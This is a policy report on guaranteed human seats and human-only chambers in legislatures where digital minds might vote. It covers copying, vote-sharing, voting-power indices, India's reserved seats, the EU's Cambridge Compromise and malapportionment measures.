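# Human-only chambers and guaranteed seats for humans in legislatures shared with digital minds

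## Why humans might need guaranteed seats

A human-only chamber is a separate house of a legislature whose members must all be human. Guaranteed seats, a milder measure, are places in a shared chamber that only members of a named group may hold, whatever that group's share of the electorate. Both could address a problem that no country has yet. If digital minds could vote and were cheap to copy, human voters might shrink to a small fraction of the electorate within a few years. They would then lose any vote in which the two groups opposed each other.

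A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It could be an AI or an upload, which copies the structure of a particular human brain. Philosophers disagree about what would entitle such a mind to political rights. Many look to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reject that test. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's definition of a citizen, which requires a sense of justice and a conception of the good (roughly, a view of what is worth pursuing in life). They argue that a machine that feels nothing could in principle have both capacities, and would then have a claim to full political enfranchisement. They add that no current system qualifies, and that future ones probably won't unless someone deliberately designs them to. On either view, each qualifying mind has its own claim to a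 vote, so the number of such minds matters a great deal.

### What copying does to one person, one vote

"One person, one vote" depends on facts about human bodies that normally don't need stating. People are discrete and easy to count, and each remains a single individual in a single body from one election to the next. All of this could be false of software. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe, if a system makes equivalent copies of itself at will and later merges with them, there may be no clear answer to how many persons it contains.

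Digital populations could also grow much faster than human ones. A human needs nine months of gestation and, in most democracies, another eighteen years before voting, while a copied digital mind is an adult from the start. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that only the supply of hardware limits exact copying, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers its cost. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. They also expect rapid turnover, because an owner can delete an obsolete mind and run the newest edition on the same machine. This turnover may matter as much to the electoral roll as growth does, because anyone who replaces one edition with the next also replaces a set of voters.

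The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a being with a humanlike mind that can divide and merge at will. On Monday it is one individual. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand duplicates, who do different jobs. On Wednesday they merge into one individual who remembers everything they all did. On Thursday it divides into a thousand again, but this time 200 of the copies leave permanently to lead their own lives.

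If a digital being can split into a thousand copies and merge again, and every copy has a full vote, the being can cast a thousand votes in a Tuesday election and one in a Wednesday election. It therefore has a strong incentive to divide just before the polls open. Making all the copies share a single vote removes that incentive, but it leaves the 200 copies who left with a thousandth of a vote each. They could recover their influence only by merging back, which Schwitzgebel notes might resemble a death sentence for someone who wants to go on living separately. Neither rule treats the being as "one person" in the sense that electoral law has always assumed.

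### The example polity

In a hypothetical country with 10 million human voters, a 300-seat assembly allots seats in strict proportion to the number of voters in each group. If the country enfranchises 90 million digital minds, humans become 10% of the electorate and elect 30 members. If the digital electorate later grows to 990 million, the human share falls to 1%, which is enough to elect 3 members.

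In this example, no human has lost the vote and the human population has not changed. This is swamping, in which the rapid creation of digital voters reduces human voters to a small minority. The digital population's second increase, from 90 million to 990 million, takes only about three and a half doublings. If it doubled every year, the human delegation would fall from 30 seats to 3 within one four-year parliament. By comparison, a human population growing at 1 per cent a year takes about seventy years to double.

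Being a small minority would not harm humans if the digital majority were divided, and it might well be. Shulman and Bostrom remark that some digital minds would differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. An electorate like that could split along dozens of lines, and several sides would court human voters. But copying an AI can yield a whole population of agents with identical motives, as Bostrom and Shulman note in a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). Ninety million voters copied from ten originals may hold ten opinions between them, and the members they elect would form a few very large blocs. How badly humans fare therefore depends on how the digital voters were created as well as how many there are.

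### The argument from political equality

Shulman and Bostrom's argument starts from principles that most democrats already hold and does not depend on digital minds being hostile. If digital minds have at least the moral status of humans, political equality gives each of them the same say as a human. If they reproduce quickly, they will become an enormous supermajority. Democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights.

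Their example of a basic income shows why this should worry humans even if the majority votes in good conscience. A digital mind may need far less money to live on than a human does, because it has no use for food, housing or medicine. Suppose the state pays everyone the same stipend from a fixed budget while the digital population multiplies. The stipend falls towards what a digital mind needs, which is less than a human needs to survive. Giving more to those who benefit more from each dollar would be even worse for humans, since the money that keeps one human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

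Bostrom and Shulman suggest that once a manufacturer can mass-produce minds that are sure to support whatever cause it chooses, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or control the creation of such minds. They present this, like the rest of the paper, as tentative. The threat comes as much from humans as from machines, because a company or a rich individual with enough computing power could manufacture an electorate, and whoever could afford the most voters would win elections.

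In the earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict the practice, perhaps by requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or by issuing reproductive permits under a quota. Shulman and Bostrom reason that if such limits would be acceptable for humans with these powers, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds that really have them. The 2023 paper adds that the law might penalize illegal mass replication by restricting the political power of the resulting copies.

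Enforcement is the weak point of this approach. Bostrom and Shulman accept that to stop people from making minds in secret, society would have to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing one, including privately owned computers. That would take a great deal of surveillance, and any gaps in it would let the electorate grow anyway. The alternative is to change the voting system, and guaranteed seats are one way to do that. They are attractive because the number of human seats stays fixed even if the authorities miss half of the digital voters.

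### Sharing or shrinking the digital vote

The main alternative to guaranteed seats is to leave the legislature unchanged and change how much a copy's vote counts. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who creates duplicates of themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Copying would then not increase a faction's voting power, so there would be no political incentive to do it.

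Another possibility is to weight each digital vote by the probability that its holder is a person. Schwitzgebel considers a society that puts that probability at 15 per cent and gives each AI 15 per cent of a human vote. He finds this unsatisfactory because if the AIs are persons, they have become second-class citizens, and if they are not, "15% of a vote could still wreak havoc."

The example polity supports his point. The table shows how many of the 300 seats humans would hold under each rule. The row for shared votes assumes that every digital voter belongs to a family of 1,000 copies that share one vote.

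| Voting rule | 90 million digital voters | 990 million digital voters |
|---|---|---|
| One full vote each | 30 | 3 |
| 15 per cent of a vote each | 128 | 19 |
| One vote per family of 1,000 copies | 297 | 273 |

Under the discount, humans lose their majority immediately, and the collapse is only delayed. Sharing prevents the collapse, but 90 million minds then elect only three members between them, so the minds, rather than the humans, have too little representation. If those minds diverged long ago and now have different jobs, friends and opinions, they would have a serious complaint.

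Vote-sharing also depends on knowing who is a copy of whom. Exact duplicates are easy to classify, but edited ones are harder. A new mind trained from scratch to hold the same opinions is not a duplicate, so it would presumably keep a full vote. Bostrom and Shulman's warning applies to mass-produced minds in general, and a manufacturer facing a vote-sharing rule would stop making exact copies. Counting minds is difficult even without evasion, because the same program may run in parallel instances, merge or erase its memories, move between machines, or lie dormant for months. Vote-sharing could still reduce the problem a good deal, and a constitution could combine it with guaranteed seats, but it probably cannot replace them if digital minds are easy to design as well as copy.

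### How soon, and how many

Whether any of this deserves attention now depends on forecasts, and those are limited. The most direct evidence comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 academics, including philosophers and cognitive scientists, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind more narrowly than this report does, as a computer system with subjective experience, and counted only systems whose capacity to be benefited or harmed was at least roughly that of a typical human.

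The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that such a mind would exist by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that they recruited largely through networks of people who already take the subject seriously, so the sample probably leans towards early and high estimates.

For the questions about growth, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was that digital minds would collectively match the welfare capacity of a million humans after two years, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. Between the second and fifth years, that is a tenfold increase every year, much faster than anything in the example polity. The number of potential voters could be well below these welfare figures, since every mind counted had at least roughly human capacity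 and some might have far more. The mean forecast for reaching a billion was also much slower than the median, at 89 years even without the respondents who answered "never", because a few people expected growth to take centuries or longer.

Public opinion may change more slowly than the population of digital minds grows. Fifty respondents estimated what share of human citizens would favour civil rights for digital minds, beyond basic protection from harm, ten years after the first digital mind appeared. Their median estimate was 30 per cent, and only a tenth expected a majority. The question gave self-ownership as its example of a civil right and did not mention the vote, which might well have less support.

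Together, the two medians suggest a period in which a very large digital population exists but the human electorate is unwilling to let it vote. Humans would still be writing the rules alone then, so they would have the most to offer if they ever meant to give digital minds the vote in exchange for guarantees.

### The law at present

No country is known to let an AI system vote. The closest case is Saudi Arabia, which in 2017 gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot from a Hong Kong company. In *Robotic personhood and its potential impact to democracy*, Szentgáli-Tóth considers the grant premature and attributes it largely to marketing. He also writes that it gave Sophia the right to vote, but he infers this from the citizenship, and it is not evidence that anyone put Sophia on an electoral roll. He opposes citizenship for robots at the current stage of technology, and his questions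 show how little electoral law covers them. He asks whether a robot's birthday is the date of its first activation, whether it comes of age eighteen years later, where it resides, and what happens to its residence while it is switched off.

Since 2022, a dozen US states have considered bills that would deny legal personhood to AI systems in advance, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI, published a declaration that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and that nobody should design systems that would deserve it. A wide range of political and civil organisations endorsed the declaration. Bans on AI personhood keep digital minds out of the electorate, so humans do not need guaranteed seats while the bans last. But a later legislature could repeal them if a human majority came to believe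 that digital minds deserved personhood.

### From sketches to a design

There seem to be no detailed published plans for a human-only chamber or a human quota, only a few sketches and open questions. Shulman and Bostrom call for "institutional or other means" to protect humans indefinitely once they are outnumbered, but the approach they mention is a digital supermajority whose members want to uphold the arrangement, and it involves no chamber. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) urge people to start early on designing institutions for the rights of digital beings. They expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and they think some agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before that acceleration begins.

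Howells-Whitaker and Lazar come closest to the constitutional question. They ask whether humans and artificial persons would share a single constitutional order or relate as two distinct groups, under something like the principles Rawls proposed for dealings between separate peoples. If there were two constitutions, they ask whether members of each group could opt in to the other's. The two groups might also need separate principles of justice, with points of constitutional contact between them. They raise these possibilities but say they cannot begin to settle them. A human-only chamber would fall between the two arrangements, because both groups would share one state and one body of law, but one institution would belong only to humans.

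A working design would have to settle four things. The first is the share of seats, because a guarantee is worth having only if that share stays fixed when the digital electorate grows elevenfold. Powers matter just as much, because a chamber that can only delay bills protects its voters far less than one that can block them. The third is membership, which covers both who elects the human seats and who may sit in them. It becomes contentious when an upload insists that it is still the person whose brain it came from. The fourth is protection against repeal. If the example polity guaranteed humans 100 of its 300 seats, digital voters would elect the other 200 members, who could abolish the human seats by simple majority unless the constitution prevented it.

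## What a fixed share of seats can block

Whether 100 human seats in a 300-seat assembly can stop a bill depends on how many votes the bill needs. Suppose an assembly has n seats, a bill needs q votes to pass, and a bloc (a set of members who vote the same way) holds b seats. If the bloc votes no, at most n − b members can vote yes. The bill fails if n − b is less than q, so the blocking share, the fewest seats that let a bloc stop the bill, is n − q + 1.

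| Votes needed to pass | Blocking share | Can 100 human members block? |
|---|---|---|
| 151 (simple majority) | 150 | No, they are 50 short |
| 200 (two-thirds) | 101 | No, they are 1 short |
| 225 (three-quarters) | 76 | Yes, with 24 to spare |

Humans need more than a third of the seats to block a bill that requires a two-thirds majority, a detail that a constitution's drafters could easily get wrong. If humans hold exactly 100 of 300 seats, the other 200 members can pass the bill alone. Giving humans one more of the 300 seats would fix this if bills need 200 votes regardless of attendance. If bills need only two-thirds of the votes cast, the 101 human members can no longer block one when two of them miss the vote and all 199 other members support it.

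A three-quarters rule also lets any 76 digital members block bills, so the assembly would struggle to pass anything controversial. Blocking bills only preserves existing law. It couldn't stop digital population growth from eroding the basic-income stipend, because that happens without a new bill. Giving only the human members a veto would avoid gridlock among digital factions, but it wouldn't raise the stipend either.

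### Measuring the power of 100 seats

Under a simple majority, 100 seats can never block a bill by themselves, and their influence depends on how the other 200 members divide. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. Any two members make a majority and none has one alone, so the member with 15 per cent is as powerful as the member with 48. In the early Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result, because a proposal needed 12 votes and every other country had an even number of them (Numbers and Shapes, a mathematics blog, *Voting power*).

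Two indices measure this. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and John Banzhaf reinvented in 1965, is based on how often a given voter would decide whether a bill passes. With n voters, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of the others supporting the bill, and the index is the fraction of these in which the bill passes with the given voter's support and fails without it.

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) introduced the other index. Here the voters join the bill's supporters one at a time, and the voter who brings the total up to q is pivotal. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal.

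A bloc that always votes together counts as one voter in these calculations. If the 200 digital members form a single bloc, they can pass any bill without human votes, and the humans can't pass any bill without them. Human votes never change the result, so human power is zero on both indices.

Now suppose the digital members split into blocs of 101 and 99. No bloc has the necessary 151 votes, but any two do. The human bloc decides the result when exactly one digital bloc votes yes, which happens in two of the four possible combinations, so its Banzhaf index is a half. The other two blocs have the same index, so each bloc has a third of the total power. The Shapley–Shubik index also gives each bloc a third, because three blocs can join a coalition in six orders, whichever joins second is pivotal, and each bloc is second in two of the six.

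The table extends the calculation to other splits and gives the human bloc's share of the total power in each. Humans hold a third of the seats in every row.

| How the 200 digital members divide | Human share (Shapley–Shubik) | Human share (Banzhaf) |
|---|---|---|
| One bloc of 200 | 0% | 0% |
| 151 and 49 | 0% | 0% |
| 150 and 50 | 17% | 20% |
| 149 and 51 | 33% | 33% |
| 101 and 99 | 33% | 33% |
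| 67, 67 and 66 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 members voting separately | 50% | almost 100% |

If two members of a 151-member digital bloc join its rival, humans go from having no power to having as much as either bloc. Humans do better still with three roughly equal digital blocs, because they then need only one ally to pass a bill, while all three digital blocs must agree to pass one without human votes.

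The result in the last row depends heavily on the assumptions. As Napel explains, the Banzhaf index treats each voter as independently and equally likely to vote yes or no. Two hundred digital members voting this way would nearly always split almost evenly, so a united human bloc would settle almost every vote. But it is unreasonable to expect copies of the same mind to vote independently.

Power in this sense also differs from getting one's way. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagines a committee in which 90 per cent of the members vote yes. Those members are satisfied with the outcome, but none of them can change it, so nobody needs to seek their votes. Humans could likewise be satisfied with a friendly digital bloc's decisions for years and still have no way to resist if its views changed.

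### Would digital members vote alike?

Human parties also vote as blocs, but their leaders have to use promotions, threats and concessions to persuade members who have their own careers and constituents. Copies with identical goals would need much less persuading. Bostrom and Shulman add that a population of copies provides a large dataset for predicting how its members will behave, so an organiser might know the result of a vote in advance.

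Research on language models gives some indirect evidence about minds that are not copies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding similar models would barely help, because a panel of any size with that correlation is worth at most 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. On this and two similar datasets, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

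*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so better models may be more alike. But both studies concern mistakes on questions with an accepted answer, while political votes also depend on interests and values. Two models that misread the same sentence could still vote differently on a tax rate. Even on the sentence task, all nine of Kohli's models agreed on only 319 of the 1,000 items.

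Digital minds of different designs might disagree widely. One group might care most about cheap electricity and another about protection from deletion. Bostrom and Shulman also worry that once minds are easy to modify, employers or political movements could make them extremely loyal to rival factions. That would endanger the country, but two hostile digital blocs of about 100 members each would both need human votes to pass laws.

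Gelman's model suggests that a ruling bloc might not last. In a nine-member committee whose members vote separately and at random, each has a 27 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote. If five of them agree to cast all their votes for whatever most of the five prefer, their chances rise to 37.5 per cent each and everyone else's fall to zero. The four outsiders then have a strong incentive to persuade a bloc member to defect. In the 300-seat assembly, a binding bloc of 151 digital members would shut out the other 49 digital members as completely as the 100 humans. Together, these 149 outsiders would need only two defectors to gain a majority.

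Digital minds may be better than humans at preventing defection. Bostrom and Shulman think AI could make promises more stable, and they describe "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement on its parties. If the bloc of 151 had such a system, the two defections might never happen.

### When humans split

Human members can also divide, and many of them would side with digital minds on some questions. Suppose they form parties of 60 and 40 and face digital blocs of 101 and 99. The party of 60 can make a majority with either digital bloc, but the party of 40 can't change the result however the other parties combine. The larger human party has a third of the total voting power and the smaller one has none.

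Human members can also lose their power to block a bill if they split. Under the three-quarters rule, the 200 digital members need 25 human votes to pass a bill, and they might win them by offering some human members' constituencies a concession that matters little to the digital majority. Humans would still hold their 100 guaranteed seats, but the other 75 human members could no longer stop the bill.

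### What seats bring without a block

Members who can't stop a bill can still question ministers and put objections on the public record, where journalists and voters may take them up. They may also learn of a plan early enough to organise against it. Committee seats could matter more, since committees often settle the details of a bill before the full assembly votes. A digital majority drafting rules for electricity rationing might overlook how quickly an unheated house becomes dangerous for an elderly person, and a human on the committee could get an exemption that would hardly inconvenience the majority.

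Human members could also trade votes. Suppose the digital members split 110 to 90 over who owns an edited copy of a mind, and most human members don't care. The 100 human votes would decide the matter, so human members could exchange them for support on housing or medicine, which few digital minds need. Such trades might be easy to arrange because the two groups want different things. But a united digital majority would have no reason to trade. It could also cut human members' speaking time or keep them off committees, unless the constitution protected these rights along with the seats.

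### Reserved seats in India

India's constitution reserves constituencies in state and national elections for the scheduled castes and scheduled tribes, the official names for groups that have long faced discrimination or isolation. Only members of the group may stand in a reserved constituency, but every voter there may vote. About a quarter of India's legislators hold such seats. Few of them would have won elsewhere. In 1967 the scheduled castes held only 4 of the 2,723 unreserved seats in state assemblies, and the scheduled tribes held 8.

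In *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?* (working paper 2002, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2003), Pande tested whether these seats changed policy. States with more reserved seats also have more voters from the two groups, who might influence policy anyway. To separate the effect of the seats from that of the voters, Pande used a delay in the law. A group's share of the population changes every year, but its share of seats changes only at an election after new census estimates arrive. She compared 16 states between 1960 and 1992, controlling for each group's population, lasting differences between states and changes that affected the whole country.

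When the scheduled castes' share of seats rose by one percentage point, the share of state government jobs reserved for the scheduled castes and tribes rose by about 0.6 points. The same increase in the scheduled tribes' share of seats raised the share of state spending on tribal welfare by almost one point, a large rise for programmes that averaged about 3 per cent of spending. The tribal welfare result stayed close to one point in Pande's alternative tests, while the jobs result fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 points.

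The gains did not extend to every policy. Seats reserved for scheduled castes had no detectable effect on welfare spending for those castes, and seats reserved for tribes had no detectable effect on job quotas. Total spending didn't rise either. Education's share of the budget fell by a little under 0.4 percentage points for each additional percentage point of seats that was reserved, so some of the money for the gains probably came from education.

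The main results held when Pande accounted for whether the ruling party depended on reserved members for its majority, which suggests they had some influence even when the government could survive without them. They could also act together. Pande cites an account of minority legislators in the 1967–72 national parliament voting as a bloc to defeat the governing Congress party on a motion about their constitutional safeguards. But scheduled-caste and tribal members sometimes competed. When a state's ruling party relied on scheduled-caste members for its majority, the share of spending that went to tribal welfare was about 0.7 percentage points lower.

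Results from India's village councils are less encouraging. EGAP's research brief *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?* concludes that the village quotas it examined were probably not effective in reducing inequalities for disadvantaged groups, though it covers only one election cycle. Some council chief posts are also reserved, but according to *Why Political Reservations*, the chief is the only council member with a full-time appointment. A policy change under a reserved chief is therefore weak evidence for what an ordinary reserved seat can do.

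Pande's model limits how far the Indian results apply to humans in a legislature shared with digital minds. In the model, reserved seats change policy only if parties can't fully commit their candidates to a programme before the election, and only if legislators outside the majority have some say in the bargaining. If the majority simply imposes its preferences, it blocks spending aimed at the minority, even if the minority holds just under half the seats. A digital majority split between competing parties might bargain with human members much as Indian parties did with legislators in reserved seats. A majority bloc of 200 copies with the same goals would fit the case in which the model predicts that reserved seats have no effect on policy.

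## How many seats: giving a small group more than its numbers

A constitution can fix the number of human seats, or it can adopt a formula that converts each group's population into seats. A formula applies one rule to both groups, and nobody has to renegotiate it after every census. But a strictly proportional formula would give humans in the example polity only 3 of the 300 seats once they were 1 per cent of voters. Formulas that protect small groups instead use degressive proportionality, which gives larger groups more seats in total but fewer per head.

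The European Parliament is the best-known legislature that gives smaller groups more seats than their share of the population. Each of the European Union's 27 member countries elects its own members, and the largest country has well over a hundred times as many people as the smallest. Grimmett (2011), in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*, quotes the definition of this principle that the Parliament adopted in 2007. A member from a more populous country must represent more people than a member from a less populous one, and no country may have more seats than a country with a larger population.

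If humans and digital minds are the only two groups, humans can hold at most half the seats once digital voters outnumber them, because a smaller group may not have more seats than a larger one. Guaranteeing humans 100 of 300 seats meets both conditions, whether there are 90 million digital voters or 990 million.

### The Cambridge Compromise

The EU's treaty gives every country at least 6 seats and at most 96, and it limits the whole Parliament to 751. Many different allocations fit these rules. In January 2011 seven mathematicians and a political scientist met in Cambridge, at the request of the Parliament's constitutional committee, to recommend a formula. Their proposal, the Cambridge Compromise, gives a country with population p this many seats:

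min(5 + p/d, 96), rounded up

Every country gets a base of 5 seats. The divisor d is the same for all countries, and officials adjust it until the total comes to 751. With 2011 populations, a divisor of 819,000 gives that total. Malta, with about 413,000 people, gets 5 + 0.5, which rounds up to 6 seats. Sweden, with 9.3 million, gets 5 + 11.4, which rounds up to 17. Germany, with 82 million, would get 105, but the ceiling limits it to 96. Each Maltese member then represents about 69,000 people and each German member 852,000, roughly twelve times as many.

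Rounding to whole seats can break the definition's requirement that each member from a larger country represent more people. Under the formula, France would have had one member for every 761,000 people and the slightly smaller United Kingdom one for every 766,000. The Cambridge group recommended testing this requirement before rounding, and the Parliament later changed its definition accordingly.

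Grimmett notes that the base seats treat countries as equals, while the remaining seats treat citizens as equals, except where the ceiling applies. A legislature shared with digital minds could likewise give each kind of mind the same number of base seats and divide the rest according to how many individuals of each kind there are.

### Why governments still bargain

The formula would have taken seats from middle-sized countries. Portugal, Hungary and the Czech Republic would each have dropped from 22 seats to 18, while France would have risen from 74 to 85. The national leaders in the European Council must approve any allocation unanimously, so each of the losing countries had a veto, but the proposal never reached that vote. According to Grimmett, the only speakers who supported it in the committee's second debate were the member responsible for the file and one other. The committee had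 asked for a formula that was durable, transparent and impartial to politics. In the end it only proposed talks about a formula, and it dropped the requirement that the formula be impartial to politics.

Britain's departure from the EU then made the problem easier to postpone. *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* (Subotić and Dimitrov, 2026) reports that the departure freed 73 seats, of which other countries took 27 at once and 15 more for the 2024 election. The Parliament now has 720 members. Even with spare seats, governments haggled over single ones. In July 2023 the Spanish presidency offered France two more seats than the Parliament had proposed and Belgium one more, but Agence Europe reported that the compromise failed.

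The European Council has asked the European Parliament to propose, by the end of 2026, a permanent method for allocating its seats. A 2024 draft from a parliamentary committee favoured a mix of base seats, proportional seats and seats based on the square root of population, but it had the word "placeholder" in place of the formula. In January 2026, Subotić and Dimitrov found that there was still no binding formula, and they expected bargaining to settle the seats for the term that starts in 2029.

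A country that expected to enfranchise digital minds would find it easier to agree on a formula beforehand, when no digital member had a seat to lose. It would also need a rule for deadlock. The European Parliament's draft points out that nobody can organise an election until the number of seats is decided. If humans and digital minds had to agree on a new allocation each time, either group could hold up the election. Keeping the old allocation until both agreed would prevent this, and would also favour humans as long as the digital population kept growing.

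### The square-root rule

Lionel Penrose's square-root rule gives each group voting weight in proportion to the square root of its population, so a group nine times as large as another gets three times the weight. The rule follows from a calculation about individual voters, whereas a base number of seats is a political choice.

Suppose each group sends a delegation that casts all its votes for whatever most of the group wants. A voter can change the delegation's position only if everyone else in the group is evenly split. If N people vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of an even split is about √(2/(πN)). That is about 1 in 4,000 for 10 million people and 1 in 12,000 for 90 million. A voter in the larger group is a third as likely to decide the group's position, so giving its delegation three times the voting power of the smaller group's gives voters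 in both groups equal influence.

The calculation depends heavily on people voting independently, and they don't. A recession or a scandal moves millions of votes in the same direction, so large electorates don't reliably produce closer results than small ones. It is more realistic to assume that the typical winning margin, as a percentage, is the same in both. A voter's chance of being decisive is then inversely proportional to the size of the electorate, so a voter among 90 million has a ninth of the chance of a voter among 10 million. Equal influence therefore requires ordinary proportional seats, and the calculation no longer supports giving humans extra weight.

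Copied minds make the assumption that voters are independent even less plausible. If 90 million copies of ten originals counted as only ten independent voters, the square-root rule would give humans all 300 seats after rounding. Few people would think it fair to deny 90 million voters any representation because they agreed with each other.

Penrose's method also concerns voting power, which isn't the same as seats. If humans were 10 per cent of voters, it would give them 75 seats in 300, one too few to block a measure even if passing it took three-quarters of the votes. The method works better when there are many delegations and none dominates. In 2004 two scholars at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków proposed a version for the Council of the EU, where each national government casts a single block of votes, but the governments did not adopt it.

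### What growth does to each formula

The table compares four rules in the 300-seat assembly. The base rule gives each group 30 seats and distributes any remaining seats by population. The last column shows the results if the 990 million digital voters have registered as nine groups of 110 million.

| Rule | Human seats, 90 million digital voters | Human seats, 990 million | Human seats, 990 million in nine groups |
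|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Square root | 75 | 27 | 10 |
| Base of 30 per group | 54 | 32 | 30 |
| Fixed 100 human seats | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The square-root rule slows the decline in the human share but doesn't stop it. Once the digital population is much larger than the human one, every hundredfold increase cuts the human share to about a tenth of what it was. With only two groups, the base rule stops the decline at 30 seats, because the base is a fixed minimum. No formula based only on population can do this, because humans will keep losing seats as long as digital growth affects the result.

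### How splitting defeats a formula

A formula that favours small groups also rewards a large group for dividing. Under the square-root rule, a group that splits into k equal parts multiplies its total weight by √k. If the digital group splits into nine, its weight triples and humans fall from 9 per cent of the seats to about 3 per cent. If the digital voters form 99 groups of 10 million, humans get exactly 1 per cent, as they would under proportional allocation. With 990 groups of a million each, humans get about 0.3 per cent, or a single seat, which is less than their share of the population.

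Base seats have a similar weakness, because nine digital groups and one human group with 30 seats each would fill the whole assembly, leaving no room for an eleventh group unless the base shrinks. The Cambridge group discussed this problem because the EU expects new members. One idea was to cap base seats at a fixed share of the Parliament, perhaps 25 per cent, and lower the minimum as more countries joined. If the example polity kept 60 base seats in total, each of the ten groups would get 6 of them, and humans would have only 8 seats altogether.

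Splitting digital voters into several groups can even make a lawful guarantee unlawful. If they count as one group, 100 human seats satisfy the European definition of degressive proportionality. If they count as nine groups, each larger than the human population, no group may have fewer seats than humans do, so humans can hold at most 30.

The United States has seen a version of this with territory. Every state has two senators whatever its population, and Congress can admit a new state by ordinary law. Between November 1889 and July 1890, North Dakota, South Dakota, Montana, Washington, Idaho and Wyoming joined the union. The 1890 census counted about 1.2 million people in the six states, a fifth of New York's population, but they elected twelve senators to New York's two. Splitting the Dakota Territory into two states gave it four senators instead of two. Republican leaders had pressed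 for the division, and all twelve of the new states' first senators were Republicans.

Congress needed settled land to create new states, but a digital majority that controlled the register of groups could create new groups whenever it liked. It might have honest reasons to do so, since digital minds of different designs could have little in common. Forbidding them to organise separately would be unfair and hard to enforce. It would be simpler to give humans a fixed share of the assembly and let digital groups divide the rest among themselves. Humans would then lose no seats however many groups appeared.

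### Measuring the imbalance

A fixed share creates malapportionment, a gap between groups' shares of seats and their shares of the population. Samuels and Snyder (2001), in *The Value of a Vote*, measured it in 78 countries. If group i has a share sᵢ of the seats and vᵢ of the population, the index is

½ Σ |sᵢ − vᵢ|

The formula halves the sum because the sum counts every misplaced seat twice, once for the group that lacks it and once for the group that holds it. An index of 0.2 means that a fifth of the seats would have to move to make the chamber proportional. If humans had half the seats and 1 per cent of the population, the index would be ½(0.49 + 0.49), or 0.49.

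The table compares three human guarantees with Samuels and Snyder's late-1990s values for real upper houses. A more recent calculation also gives 0.36 for the US Senate.

| Chamber | Index |
|---|---|
| Argentina's Senate | 0.49 |
| Humans with 150 of 300 seats, 1% of population | 0.49 |
| Brazil's Senate | 0.40 |
| US Senate | 0.36 |
| Humans with 100 of 300 seats, 1% of population | 0.32 |
| Germany's Bundesrat | 0.24 |
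| Humans with 100 of 300 seats, 10% of population | 0.23 |

On this index, giving humans a third of the seats would be less extreme than the US Senate even after the digital population had reached 990 million. But with two groups the index can never exceed the smaller group's share of seats, so it barely changes as the digital population grows beyond that. The number of people per seat is more revealing. Each of the 100 human members represents 100,000 voters. Each digital member represents 450,000 at first and nearly 5 million when the digital population reaches 990 million, so the ratio rises from 4.5 to about 50. Another tenfold increase in the digital population would raise the ratio to almost 500, while the index would stay at about 0.33.

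Differences in voting weight in the US Senate have also widened. In the first census, in 1790, Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, the smallest state. By 2020 California had about 69 times as many as Wyoming, so a guarantee of 100 seats for humans, if they were 1 per cent of the population, would still be within the American range. The comparison favours the guarantee, though, because a Californian who wants a weightier vote can move to Wyoming, while a digital mind can't become human unless the law counts some uploads as human.

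### What extra seats are worth

Over-represented places seem to get more public money. The clearest evidence comes from the US states, where many legislatures gave rural counties far more seats per head than cities until courts ordered equal districts in the 1960s. *Equal Votes, Equal Money* (Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder, 2002) compared what counties received from their state governments before and after the court orders. Counties with more seats per head had received more money per head, and those that lost seats then received a smaller share. The change moved about $7 billion a year towards counties that had been under-represented. Because courts imposed the change, the result is less likely to reflect some other difference between the counties.

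Over-representation can also change policy more broadly. In *The Conservative Policy Bias of US Senate Malapportionment*, Johnson and Miller recalculated 804 important Senate votes between 1961 and 2019, using weights closer to state populations but still favourable to small states. They concluded that equal representation of states had systematically biased policy outcomes in a conservative direction. They kept each senator's vote the same, but under different weights party leaders might have drafted different bills and bargained with different senators.

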